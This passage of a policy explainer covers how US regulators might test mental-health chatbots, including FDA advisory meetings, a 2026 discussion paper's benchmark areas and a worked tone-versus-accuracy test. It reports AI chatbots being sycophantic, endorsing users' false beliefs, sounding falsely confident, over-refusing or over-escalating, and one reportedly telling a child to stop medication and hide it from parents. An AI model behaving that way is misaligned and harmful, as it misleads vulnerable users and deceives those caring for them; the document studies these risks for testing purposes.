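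Derrick Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, defended the current boundary between wellness products and medical devices. He argued that existing rules already address the main risks of low-risk wellness tools, and that Ash repeatedly tells users it cannot diagnose them. Such notices are better evidence of what the company intends than of whether a distressed user is safe.

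Relying on intended use lets makers work out in advance which rules apply, whereas a test based on actual use could classify every general assistant as a medical device. The drawback is that the strictest checks apply to products that hardly anyone uses yet, not to the chatbots that millions already consult.

### The advisory committee's hypothetical therapist

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of mostly outside experts, how it should evaluate generative AI devices for mental health. The chair, cardiologist Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting was not about broadly available chatbots. The panel's advice does not bind the FDA, and the agency's briefing was labelled as neither draft nor final guidance.

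The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a hypothetical product that the panel considered. A patient with major depressive disorder has become tearful under growing stress and has consistently refused therapy, but will try software. A clinician prescribes a language model that produces replies to "mimic a conversation with a human therapist", so the human-like persona was part of the device description from the outset. The device is a standalone treatment for adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy, to use by themselves at home.

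Anthony Becker, a US Navy psychiatrist and guest speaker, gave the fullest account of sycophancy. He too attributed it to training on people's ratings. He pointed out that giving way to a user can also improve accuracy, when the model was wrong and the user was right. A fair test would have to count changes that improve accuracy as well as those that reduce it.

Becker was also concerned about misplaced confidence. He described a test in which researchers altered medical exam questions, removing the right answer from some and adding made-up organs to others. Accuracy dropped sharply, yet most models consistently rated their confidence at five out of five. A confident tone is therefore a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Becker considered this especially worrying in psychiatry, which depends heavily on managing uncertainty.

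Another guest, Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily, also named sycophancy as a risk in consumer products. The panel members seem to have given it less attention. According to the minutes, the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), they stressed risks including missed signs of harm, invented or unsafe advice, bias, changes in performance over time, and overuse or dependence. Neither the minutes nor the 24-hour summary lists sycophancy among these risks.

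Members discussed whether a chatbot should seem human. Bhatt asked Nicholas Jacobson, a developer of the Therabot chatbot, whether reminders that a chatbot is not a person stop users from treating it as one. Jacobson, who had disclosed an interest in it, answered that Therabot's design continuously signals that it is a tool. Thomas Maddox, a cardiologist on the panel, argued that reminders alone cannot overcome automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and that regulators may need to limit what such systems can do. Jacobson agreed that patients will form a bond with a therapy tool, but said good design should direct that bond towards treatment and away from companionship.

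Maddox's objection is a serious problem for the panel's advice on labelling, which relied heavily on disclosure. Members wanted the product to state clearly that it is an AI system and not a human therapist. They also wanted it to explain its purpose and limits, give crisis information and warn against excessive use. Zuckerman doubted that patients who avoid therapy would heed warnings.

Members recommended that monitoring after sale track changes in performance, patterns of engagement and possible overuse, and include a clear way for patients and clinicians to report harm. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted makers to also address changes in a model's behaviour before the FDA authorised it. Jacobson proposed that developers run the continuing tests and that the FDA audit how they run them. Two speakers from MIT wanted independent researchers to have access so that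 they could test a chatbot with simulated patients. This method could, in principle, detect a shift in tone that the developer had missed.

The FDA then asked about three ways of selling the device over the counter, meaning without a prescription. The panel considered all of them significantly riskier:

- For people already diagnosed with depression, members would consider only mild cases. They wanted a reliable check of the diagnosis and evidence as strong as for supervised use.
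- For people with no diagnosis, the device would diagnose depression as well as treat it. Members thought current AI could not reliably assess severity, detect suicidal thoughts or rule out other illnesses.
- For several conditions related to sadness, again without a prior diagnosis, members saw the highest risk of all.

The members also warned of unhealthy parasocial relationships, in which a user comes to see the chatbot as a person and forms a one-sided attachment to it. Their concern grew when the FDA asked about patients aged 21 or younger. They wanted strict limits on use, continuous oversight by clinicians and large trials in young people, and they were strongly uncomfortable with any over-the-counter version.

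The FDA has not turned this advice into rules. In August 2026 it requested comments on a discussion paper about generative AI devices of all kinds, but the paper imposes no requirements (FDA, 2026).

### Where device rules already touch style

Once a chatbot counts as a device and needs FDA review, several ordinary requirements affect how it talks, although they don't mention warmth or sycophancy.

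Human factors testing examines whether people can use a device safely. The FDA tells makers to consider the users, the setting and the user interface, and then confirm that they have reduced the hazards of use. Its examples of interface use include unpacking, calibrating and cleaning a device. A chatbot's interface consists mostly of its replies, so the same logic would support testing whether a tearful user understands a warning delivered in a soothing voice, or trusts a confident answer too much. At an earlier meeting, in 2024, members of the committee warned that human-like presentation could lead to over-reliance and recommended usability testing to reduce it.

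Labelling rules govern the instructions, the warnings and the summary of clinical evidence. They do much less about the conversation itself.

Rules about later changes could also matter, because developers can easily change a chatbot's tone. A maker can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lists future modifications, explains how the company will test them and assesses their effects. Guerrieri asked the committee what limits should apply to automatic updates of a generative AI device. The meeting documents do not settle whether a new system prompt that makes a therapy chatbot friendlier would have to be included in such a plan.

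Special controls are the most direct legal way to require a test of whether a chatbot's tone affects its accuracy. If the FDA authorised a therapy chatbot through De Novo, it could require the maker to show that the chatbot's answers stay correct when its tone is warm and the user is upset. Makers of later chatbots of the same device type would then have to meet the same requirement. The FDA already has this power, but it has not yet authorised a product of this kind.

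### What would a sham chatbot be?

Tone complicates clinical trials of such a product. People with psychiatric conditions often improve on a placebo, so the FDA usually expects trials of mental health software to use a convincing sham. The sham should match the real product in everything except the therapeutic element, including how long people use it and what using it is like. Designers of a breathing app could replace the breathing exercise with something inert, but it is hard to say which part of a chatbot is the treatment and whether that includes its tone.

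Scott asked the committee, "what would be an ideal sham arm?" She also asked how to match the attention that patients receive. Because therapists regard warmth as part of treatment, an equally warm sham might also treat people.

A product's measured benefit depends on the comparison group. Suppose that average depression scores fall by 8 points with the full chatbot, by 6 with an equally friendly chatbot that offers no CBT exercises, and by 2 among people on a waiting list. The product's benefit is 6 points compared with the waiting list and 2 compared with the chatbot without exercises. The 4-point difference comes from attention, expectation and warmth, and the trial cannot show how much each contributes.

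A cold, terse sham chatbot would not solve the problem, because participants might guess that they had the dummy version and give up. That would spoil the blinding and could exaggerate the real product's benefit. A very agreeable sham might endorse a depressed person's bleak beliefs and make the real product look better by harming the comparison group.

The panel wanted stronger comparisons than the waiting list used in the Therabot trial, but it did not choose a sham design. A trial could randomly assign patients to a warm or neutral chatbot, each with or without the CBT exercises. This four-version design would need more participants, but it would show whether warmth helps, whether it causes harm, and whether the exercises work without it. A product could be authorised after a trial that compared only one friendly version with a waiting list, but that trial would not show what the tone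 contributed.

### What has reached patients by late 2026

At the November 2025 meeting, FDA officials said that it had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of which used generative AI for a mental health condition. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026) found that there were still none on 29 September 2026, when the FDA's list had grown to 1,614 authorisations. The GAO report of 20 November, described earlier, confirms that the FDA had still authorised no mental health chatbot.

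The gap concerns only generative AI. The FDA's briefing stated more broadly that none of the AI devices it had authorised was for mental health, but the agency's own list includes six AI aids for diagnosing autism (Moen, 2026, *can a chatbot diagnose you?*).

The FDA does clear therapy apps that have no generative chatbot. In July 2026 it cleared Motivista, a prescription smartphone app for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as lack of motivation. Kuntz (2026), in *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms*, reports that a phase 3 trial supported the 510(k) clearance and that patients use the app alongside care from a clinician.

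A generative AI therapist has nonetheless reached American patients through a pilot programme called TEMPO. According to the FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), the agency agrees not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, for devices used in care under a particular Medicare payment scheme. In return, the maker collects data on how patients fare and reports it to the FDA. *Access Unlocked Part 2*, by the law firm Manatt, says the FDA plans to admit up to ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, including behavioural health. Clinicians must supervise the treatment, and patients must give enhanced consent.

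Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* reports that four companies had joined by 21 August. Two of them work in mental health. SonderMind is developing an app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety to use alongside therapy or medication. Limbic's Unpacked is closer to the committee's imaginary therapist. It uses an AI voice to phone Medicare patients with depression for scheduled 20-minute CBT sessions.

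Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), an article by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes the safeguards. Licensed clinicians review sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over. The service excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, and patients over 80 with signs of frailty. These exclusions remove many of the people for whom an agreeable voice seems most dangerous, so good results would be weak evidence of how the same voice affects someone with delusions.

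Limbic has published more evidence than most. In a study with 227 volunteers, each participant had one live session with a human CBT therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same model inside Limbic's system of checks. Clinicians who did not know which was which rated the transcripts for therapeutic skill. Limbic's system averaged 4.5 on the rating scale, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary models, and scored higher than the human therapists. The four underlying models varied in quality when used alone but were more alike inside Limbic's system. This suggests that a developer can limit how much changing the model affects session quality.

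The ratings measure how competent a session appears, and the study did not follow patients to see whether they recovered. Innolitics lists ten components in Limbic's system, with jobs such as spotting suicidal thoughts, choosing a CBT technique and blocking harmful replies, but none is specifically meant to detect sycophancy.

The FDA says it has not yet evaluated the effectiveness of the devices for their uses in the pilot, and it is collecting that evidence while patients use them. Innolitics nevertheless infers from Limbic's admission to the pilot that the FDA considers the clinical evidence sufficient for sale. Because the required data concern patient outcomes, an overly agreeable tone would be detected only if it made patients measurably worse or a supervising clinician noticed it.

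## Would the FDA's 2026 proposal test communication before a device is sold?

It would if the FDA adopted it, but only for chatbots that count as medical devices. The FDA published the discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026 (docket FDA-2026-N-7874). The paper lists ten areas in which makers of generative AI devices might test them before sale. One is communication, including empathy and coercive language, and several others cover faults that a soothing or overconfident tone can cause.

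Nobody has to run these tests yet. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper proposes no policy change and does not specify what evidence makers should submit. The agency also left open whether its existing legal powers would be enough. A government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA intends the exercise to inform future guidance.

That guidance may be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert, notes that the FDA issued its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the key guidance only years later. In the meantime, the FDA made policy case by case, such as by accepting the first predetermined change control plans several years before Congress authorised them. It could likewise introduce a communication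 test as a special control for one therapy chatbot, well before it issues any general rule.

### Two scales of risk

The FDA suggests ranking each function of a device on two scales. The first is how independently the software acts, from giving information that doesn't direct the user, such as a heart disease risk score, to advising a particular action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

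A chatbot that only gives advice can still rank high. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA's examples put advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy near the bottom, and advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care or how to adjust insulin much higher. Software that prescribed antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat would rank below software that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

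The FDA would judge how directive an answer is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive, and by the same reasoning neither should a gentle tone. The careless sertraline reply in the earlier example ("If you feel ready to stop, trust that") sounds encouraging but steers the user towards stopping a medicine. Functions used by patients may also rank higher than those used by clinicians, because patients are less able to spot mistakes. The FDA would also look at whole conversations, since a chat that opens with general information can drift into telling someone what to do.

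Covington points out that the two scales do not settle whether a product is a device. It is also unclear how they correspond to Classes I, II and III, or how much testing each level of risk would require. The version of Robin advertised for stress, described in the previous section, could still avoid all of these requirements.

### The ten areas

The FDA calls the first stage of testing "benchmarking", which means running the device through large numbers of prepared cases without real patients. The paper's appendix, which Innolitics summarises, describes what the tests might examine.

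| Group | Area | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | Time taken to direct a user to help, over-reassurance, too little or too much escalation |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to hostile prompts, emotional manipulation and gradual drift; excessive refusals |
| Safety | Calibration, uncertainty and deferral | False confidence, and willingness to defer to a clinician |
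| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, patients with special needs |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, range of diagnoses considered, settling on an answer too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Numbers and measurements | Doses, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication and comprehension | Health literacy, empathy, coercive language, automation bias |
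| Generalisability | Robustness | Repeated runs, paraphrases, order of information, long conversations |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy |
| Agentic | Acting on the user's behalf | Safe planning, spotting tool errors, human checks before irreversible steps |

The areas tested would depend on the device's intended use and risk, and makers would set their methods and pass marks in advance. Several areas cover parts of the sycophancy problem, though none is named after it.

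Over-reassurance comes under recognising danger. Suppose a user first mentions poor sleep, later says that nothing seems worth doing, and finally says they have given their dog away. Testers would record when the chatbot directs the user to help, and whether it kept offering comfort after a clinician would have acted. The chatbot would fail if it offered too much comfort, but also if it sent the user to a crisis line at the first mention of poor sleep, because the FDA counts unnecessary escalation as a harm. The Llama model that gave some upset users crisis referrals instead of medical answers could fail for that reason.

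The FDA lists "emotional manipulation" with hostile prompts and other ways of pushing a device beyond what it is meant to do, so the term seems to mean pressure from the user rather than manipulation by the chatbot. A tester might tell a CBT chatbot that it is the only one who understands, then beg it to approve a change of medication. The chatbot would fail if it gave way, or if it became so guarded that it turned down ordinary requests.

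The calibration tests come closest to treating tone itself as a safety matter. A chatbot would fail if it sounded sure of something contested or out of date. For example, if specialists disagree about how long to continue a treatment, a chatbot that presented one view as settled would fail because of its certainty, even though some specialists hold that view. Speakers at the FDA's November 2025 committee meeting had raised the danger of such overconfidence, along with sycophancy.

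The FDA lists communication and comprehension, which has the most obvious connection with style, under clinical proficiency rather than safety. According to the law firm WSGR, the safety tests measure whether a device avoids dangerous behaviour, while the proficiency tests measure whether it can do its job. So the FDA would treat false confidence as a safety problem but coercive language as a matter of competence. That distinction looks odd for a therapy chatbot, which can harm users by pressuring them to keep talking or making them feel guilty for leaving.

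The word "empathy" is also vague. A chatbot that dismissed a user's distress would presumably lose marks, but it is less clear that one would for being too sympathetic, for example by endorsing a depressed person's belief that their friends despise them. If graders scored empathy alone, a sycophantic chatbot might do very well. Testers would need to score agreement with false beliefs separately, as Pulipaka and colleagues did in the experiments described earlier.

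The bigger gap is that none of the ten areas specifically checks whether answers stay correct when the tone changes. A maker could test medical knowledge with neutral exam questions and communication with a separate set of sad messages. A chatbot that made medical errors only when its tone was kind could pass both. The robustness tests offer the best chance of catching those errors because they include paraphrased questions, but someone would have to choose to include paraphrases worded the way a distressed person would write them.

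The tests across groups may also miss some users. In *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices*, Ruttenberg (2026), a neuroscientist and autism advocate, complains that the FDA does not mention neurodivergent people. The omission could matter for tone, since a warning in soothing or indirect language may be harder to follow for someone who takes words literally.

### Testing the product people use

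The FDA wants makers to test the final device as users will encounter it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". A foundation model is the general-purpose model, often supplied by another company, that a maker builds its product on. WSGR says prompting, guardrails, the user interface and retrieval of outside information can all change a device's performance.

This is probably the paper's most useful idea for regulating persona, because the tests would cover the system prompt as well as the model. If a maker let patients choose between a gentle and a blunt voice, it would have to test both under a strict reading, since patients would use both.

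In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, a device that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision and keeps the conversation separate from the treatment. Innolitics describes it as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol. A design like this limits how much a friendly tone can change the treatment, though the model could still soften a warning when relaying it.

Device makers that use another company's model often know little about how it was trained. The FDA therefore suggests a voluntary "master file", in which the supplier would confidentially describe the model's architecture, training data, known failures in healthcare and plans for announcing updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing one would not authorise the model for any use, and that device makers would still have to prove their own products safe and effective. The FDA acknowledges that suppliers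 have "limited incentive to disclose" this information.

### Who marks the answers, and when patients come in

A person or another language model could judge the answers, but either would have to be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the model being tested. Innolitics, which has urged the FDA since 2024 to allow language models as judges, argues that people could mark 1,000 cases instead of 10,000 and train a model to mark the rest.

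An automated judge would bring real savings, but tone is hard for it to judge. If the judge is itself sycophantic, it might give high marks to the agreeable answers it is supposed to catch, even if it is independent of the maker. Checking some of its marks against clinicians' marks would help, particularly on warm answers that contain errors. The FDA also asks whether outside organisations could run the tests or keep the questions secret, which would make it harder for developers to train their models on the answers.

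Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* compares benchmarking to a doctor's board exams and the next stage, clinical confirmation, to supervised practice. The FDA lists five ways to do the second stage, in rising order of rigour:

- Retrospective evaluation, in which the device answers messages that real patients have already written.
- Shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside ordinary care but nobody acts on its answers.
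- Conversations with trained actors who play patients.
- Review of real cases by clinicians, who may or may not know which answers came from the device.
- A prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

The first two cannot show how a tone affects patients, because no patient responds to the answers. Actors who cry, plead or argue are good at exposing a chatbot that gives in to pressure, but they will not stop taking medicine because of what it tells them. Only a study that follows patients can show whether the chatbot changes what they do. The FDA says such a study might not be necessary in every case, so a chatbot could score well on communication and go on sale without evidence of how patients act after talking to it.

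Much would also depend on what the maker compares the device with. The FDA suggests the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or "a median clinician in practice". It also asks whether the right comparison is sometimes the care a patient would otherwise get, which may be none. That last standard is lenient on tone, because a lonely patient might well prefer an overly agreeable chatbot to nothing, and might even improve, while still getting worse advice than a plainer version of the same product would give.

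### When the supplier changes the model

A chatbot can start to sound different when the company that supplies its model updates that model, even if the device maker wrote the system prompt. The FDA asks how makers could detect and respond to such changes, and mentions contracts and technical controls. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate for notice of changes and the right to stay on a fixed version. It has also proposed rerunning a performance test every night to catch unannounced model changes.

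One approach the FDA describes is to repeat the original benchmarks after a change and compare the results with the original thresholds. A predetermined change control plan could set out the procedure in advance. Repeating the tests can detect only the faults they originally covered. OpenAI's checks before the April 2025 update included no test for sycophancy, so repeating them would not have measured it. Similarly, if a maker left tone out of its original tests, repeating them would not show whether a change had affected it.

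### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

The FDA is also considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring after sale. It describes three kinds of monitoring: repeating the benchmarks on a schedule, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and checking whether performance drifts as the users or the model change. It also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring, and who would test those systems.

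Innolitics strongly supports exchanging some evidence before sale for monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of the model on one group of patients, months before anyone buys the product, and that the cost can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted, and Innolitics expects any serious maker to do it anyway. At an FDA meeting in November 2024, the firm proposed nightly monitoring as a reason for the agency to accept less evidence before sale. Innolitics builds these devices and advises other makers, so it would gain from the change, but its argument fits the case of GPT-4o, where an update caused the trouble.

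In comments connected with the FDA's first advisory meeting on generative AI, in November 2024, the consumer group Public Citizen called for new monitoring requirements. It also proposed presuming that generative AI devices, including consumer health tools, belong in Class III and need full approval before sale. Monitoring also has practical problems. 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight* reports that the American Hospital Association, responding to an earlier FDA request, asked the agency to address the infrastructure and resources needed to monitor AI devices.

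A chatbot's tone can change with any update, which is a reason to monitor it after sale. But complaints and satisfaction scores would miss much of the bad advice that flatters people. Independent clinicians who read conversations would have a better chance of catching it, provided the samples included cheerful exchanges as well as crises. Until a problem was found, patients would bear the risk of anything the tests before sale had missed.

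The case for accepting less testing before launch in return for monitoring is strongest for large clinical trials, which are slow and expensive, and much weaker for benchmarks. The Oxford researchers measured the effect of warmth with about 1,600 questions, and a company that can afford to build a therapy chatbot can also afford a test of that size before launch. The FDA could accept a smaller trial in return for monitoring and still require the benchmark.

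### What the comments asked for

The FDA took comments until 19 October. It received more than 500, with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

Responsibility was one of the main issues. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. Their argument is general, but it applies to tone because a doctor who recommends a therapy chatbot sees few of its conversations and has no control over its system prompt. The American Medical Association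 (AMA) has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) draws on the views of device makers, health systems and the companies that supply foundation models. The Chamber supports the two scales but says the line between informing and directing a user is too vague for makers or FDA reviewers to apply consistently. It wants worked examples, and it warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the categories instead of the actual risk. It largely agrees with the FDA that a device can do harm by sending people to care too often as well as too rarely, but its discussion of risk does not address the problem of reassurance any more directly than this.

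The Chamber also objects to ranking a function as riskier just because patients use it. It would instead look at what happens between the output and any clinical action, including whether a qualified person reviews the output first. For a chatbot that a depressed patient uses alone at home, this test gives much the same result as the FDA's, because nobody reviews the reply before the patient reads it.

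The Chamber's objection to the word "competency" could matter more for tone. It says the term implies a general, human-like ability, and prefers tests of the particular tasks a device should perform. Its examples are gathering information, assessing the patient, identifying treatments, recognising when to escalate and responding to new information. They don't include speaking to the patient clearly and without pressure. If the FDA took up this approach without adding communication as a separate task, a chatbot could pass every test on the list without anyone assessing how it talks.

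Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices able to do a doctor's work, and expect confusion between regulators. In the US the states license doctors and therapists, and a test modelled on a doctor's exams comes close to licensing. The objection is weaker for the communication tests alone, because the FDA already expects device makers to show that people can understand their devices and use them safely.

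## How would a test of accuracy under different tones work?

In a tone-accuracy test, testers ask the same health questions of two versions of a chatbot that differ only in tone, then count how many more errors the warmer one makes. The FDA's discussion paper does not specifically call for this comparison, though researchers have run similar ones. Several groups want companies to test chatbots for sycophancy or general safety before release, but no law appears to require a tone-accuracy test.

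### Who wants testing before release

The most detailed request came from state attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), 42 of them backed a letter dated 9 December 2025 to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. They asked the companies to run "reasonable and appropriate safety tests" for sycophantic and delusional outputs before offering a model to the public. By "delusional" they meant false or misleading, including outputs that make the software seem human. They also asked the companies to publish the results before each launch, and to let outside researchers test models early and report their findings without the company's approval.

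One incident the attorneys general cited resembles the sertraline example. A chatbot reportedly told the user of a child's account to stop taking prescribed mental health medication, then explained how to hide this from their parents. But the attorneys general did not specify any questions, grading method or pass mark. Their letter is not a law, though they warned that companies without adequate safeguards may be breaking existing laws.

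Researchers have asked for some of what such a test would need. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, by William Agnew, Jared Moore, Eric Lin and Desmond Ong, recommends benchmarks that draw on clinical expertise, trusted independent evaluators, mandatory reporting of results and access to models for outside auditors. Ibrahim and colleagues, whose experiments linked warmth to errors, argued that governance still concentrates on testing before deployment and needs to deal better with changes other companies make to a model afterwards. They did not propose a compulsory test. In a statement submitted to the Oregon Legislature, child development and mental health professionals called for independent safety testing of AI companions before companies deploy them at scale.

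Utah has gone furthest towards putting a test into law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025) describes a written policy in which the supplier of a mental health chatbot sets out its testing before release and regularly afterwards. Under the statute, as it appears on the legal site Counsel Stack, the tests should ensure that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist, but the testing clause does not mention tone. A supplier with such a policy gains a legal defence that depends on testing, but the law does not require every supplier to test.

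Other states are considering audits. In California, two bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023, would require annual independent audits of companion chatbots to protect children (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2026). The Assembly passed SB 1119 on 31 August 2026 and sent it back to the Senate (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026). A 2025 version of an earlier California bill, SB 243, also included audits to verify compliance with the bill's own requirements. Such an audit covers tone only if the law contains a rule about tone. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) follows 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. Among those that have passed at least one chamber, only Washington's have the tracker's label for sycophancy.

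Meanwhile, the Virginia Division of Legislative Services finds that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing of any kind.

### The procedure

The tester starts with a fixed set of questions that have checkable answers. For a wellbeing chatbot, these might cover doses, drug interactions, stopping a medicine, and symptoms that need urgent care. The chatbot should answer in its own words rather than by multiple choice.

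Next, the tester changes only the part of the system prompt that sets the tone, keeping the model, settings and sources of information the same. Ibrahim and colleagues used a warm prompt that told the model to talk like the user's "closest and most supportive friend" while changing only its style. The tester also has to confirm that the two versions sound different. To measure this, the Oxford team compared how likely a piece of text is to follow a phrase about a friend speaking with how likely it is to follow one about a stranger.

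Persona needs a separate comparison from tone, because if the warm version also calls itself a therapist, nobody can tell whether the tone or the claimed role caused the extra errors. *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) describes a way to score them separately, in which an AI grader rates warmth from 0 to 3 and records whether the chatbot accepted a role such as therapist, friend or partner. For spoken chatbots, the researchers also compared the warmth scores with two people's ratings of how warm the voice sounded.

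The tester then adds sentences to the questions to express emotion or a false belief. The Oxford team presented questions in nine contexts, such as a sad user, an admiring user or high stakes, each with and without a false belief, for a total of 18 conditions. Every model received the same added sentence with the same question, so no version got a more upsetting sentence than another. In the sertraline example, the user might add "I've been feeling so down about needing pills" or "I think a month is long enough".

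Some failures appear only in longer conversations. *Testing the Black Box* (2026) gives the examples of a patient who keeps playing down chest pain and a parent who wants approval for refusing a vaccine. A simulated user reacts to what the chatbot says, so conversations with the warm and neutral versions of the chatbot soon diverge. Testers then can't compare them message by message, but they can give both versions the same simulated user with the same goal and compare how the conversations end.

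A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so the tester asks each question several times. The tester should combine the runs for each question before analyzing the results, because counting five runs of 500 questions as 2,500 independent results would make the findings look more certain than they are.

Finally, clinicians with no stake in the product grade the answers against a written key. Ideally they would not know which version they were grading, but they could recognize a warm answer by its tone. To hide the tone, a tester could rewrite each answer as a plain list of medical claims before the clinicians grade it. But the list could make a warning look clear when the original was so gentle that a user would miss it, so some graders should see the original wording too.

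### A worked example

Suppose the maker of Robin, the hypothetical chatbot from the discussion of device law, tests a neutral and a warm version on 500 questions. The neutral version gets 60 wrong and the warm version 85.

| | Warm version right | Warm version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral version right | 395 | 45 |
| Neutral version wrong | 20 | 40 |

Both versions got the same 395 questions right and the same 40 wrong, so the difference in accuracy comes from the other 65. Warmth turned 45 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones, a net increase of 25 errors out of 500 questions, or 5 percentage points.

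Another 500 questions would give a slightly different result, so the tester calculates a margin of error. For paired answers, the standard error is the square root of (45 + 20 − 25²/500), divided by 500, or about 1.6 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 3.1, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.9 to 8.1 extra points. With the same error rates but a different set of 500 questions for each version, the interval would be wider, from about 0.6 to 9.4. Pairing narrows it by removing much of the variation caused by some questions being harder than others.

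The Oxford team compared its paired answers with McNemar's test, which uses only the answers that changed. If tone made no difference, a changed answer would be equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and a split as uneven as 45 to 20 would occur only about three times in 1,000. Robin's warm voice almost certainly reduces accuracy on questions like these, but a regulator also needs to know whether the reduction is too large.

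Suppose the rule requires the upper end of the interval to be no more than 3 extra points. Robin's upper end is 8.1, so Robin fails. Drug trials use the same logic to show that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than an old one.

Using the upper end of the interval makes the maker responsible for running a large enough test. If Robin's maker had used only 100 questions and found the same 5-point rise, with 9 answers wrong only when warm and 4 only when neutral, the interval would run from about −2 to 12 points. A rule that failed products only when the increase was statistically significant would pass Robin because the test was too small, while the upper-end rule would still fail it.

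The rule can also fail a chatbot whose tone does no harm. If Robin's 65 changed answers had split almost evenly, the upper end of the range would still have been slightly above 3 points. With 2,000 questions and the same share of changed answers, the margin of error would shrink to about 1.6 points, and a harmless chatbot would usually pass. A regulator that wants a 3-point limit therefore has to require a much bigger test.

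Whether the limit should be 1, 3 or 10 points is a policy decision that statistics cannot settle, and the regulator should make it before anyone sees the results. If Robin answered 100,000 similar questions a month, a 3-point increase in the error rate would mean 3,000 more wrong answers. Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous the errors are, how much users benefit from the warmth and what they would use instead. The regulator might, for example, tolerate a few more mistakes about sleep habits but almost none about overdoses.

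With a limit of zero, a warm version could pass only if it were shown to be more accurate than the neutral one. California faced a similar problem in 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations (Newsday, 2025). He said the bill might unintentionally lead to a total ban.

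A maker could also pass the test by making the neutral version worse. If that version got 80 questions wrong instead of 60, the gap would fall to 1 point, but users would be no better off. To prevent this, the regulator would also need to cap the warm version's error rate, which is 17% in Robin's case. Utah's standard avoids this problem by comparing the chatbot with a licensed therapist, but it measures the product's overall risk and doesn't isolate the effect of tone.

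### Tests that could serve

The best documented mental health test is VERA-MH, which Spring Health, a mental health company, developed with clinicians to check how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. As Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe in *VERA-MH*, one AI model plays 100 invented users, with 30 at high risk, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. The researchers recommend two conversations of up to 30 turns with each user. A second model then answers up to 35 short, mostly yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the chatbot neglected an important step.

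These answers produce ratings on five dimensions: detecting risk, confirming it, guiding the user to human care, being supportive and respecting the limits of AI. The supportive dimension directly addresses tone. A chatbot gets the worst rating if it shames users or validates them in potentially harmful ways, and a middling one if it sounds robotic. This rating is more useful than a simple warmth score because a maker cannot do well on it by pushing the tone to either extreme.

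Chatbots did poorly on an earlier version of the test. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of their ratings, 31% were best practice and 24% were high potential for harm. According to the automated grader, the chatbot failed to check whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe in half of the conversations. Belli and colleagues have since run the newer version on models including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. The newer version gives each model 20 figures instead of one score, which makes specific weaknesses easy to identify but models hard to rank.

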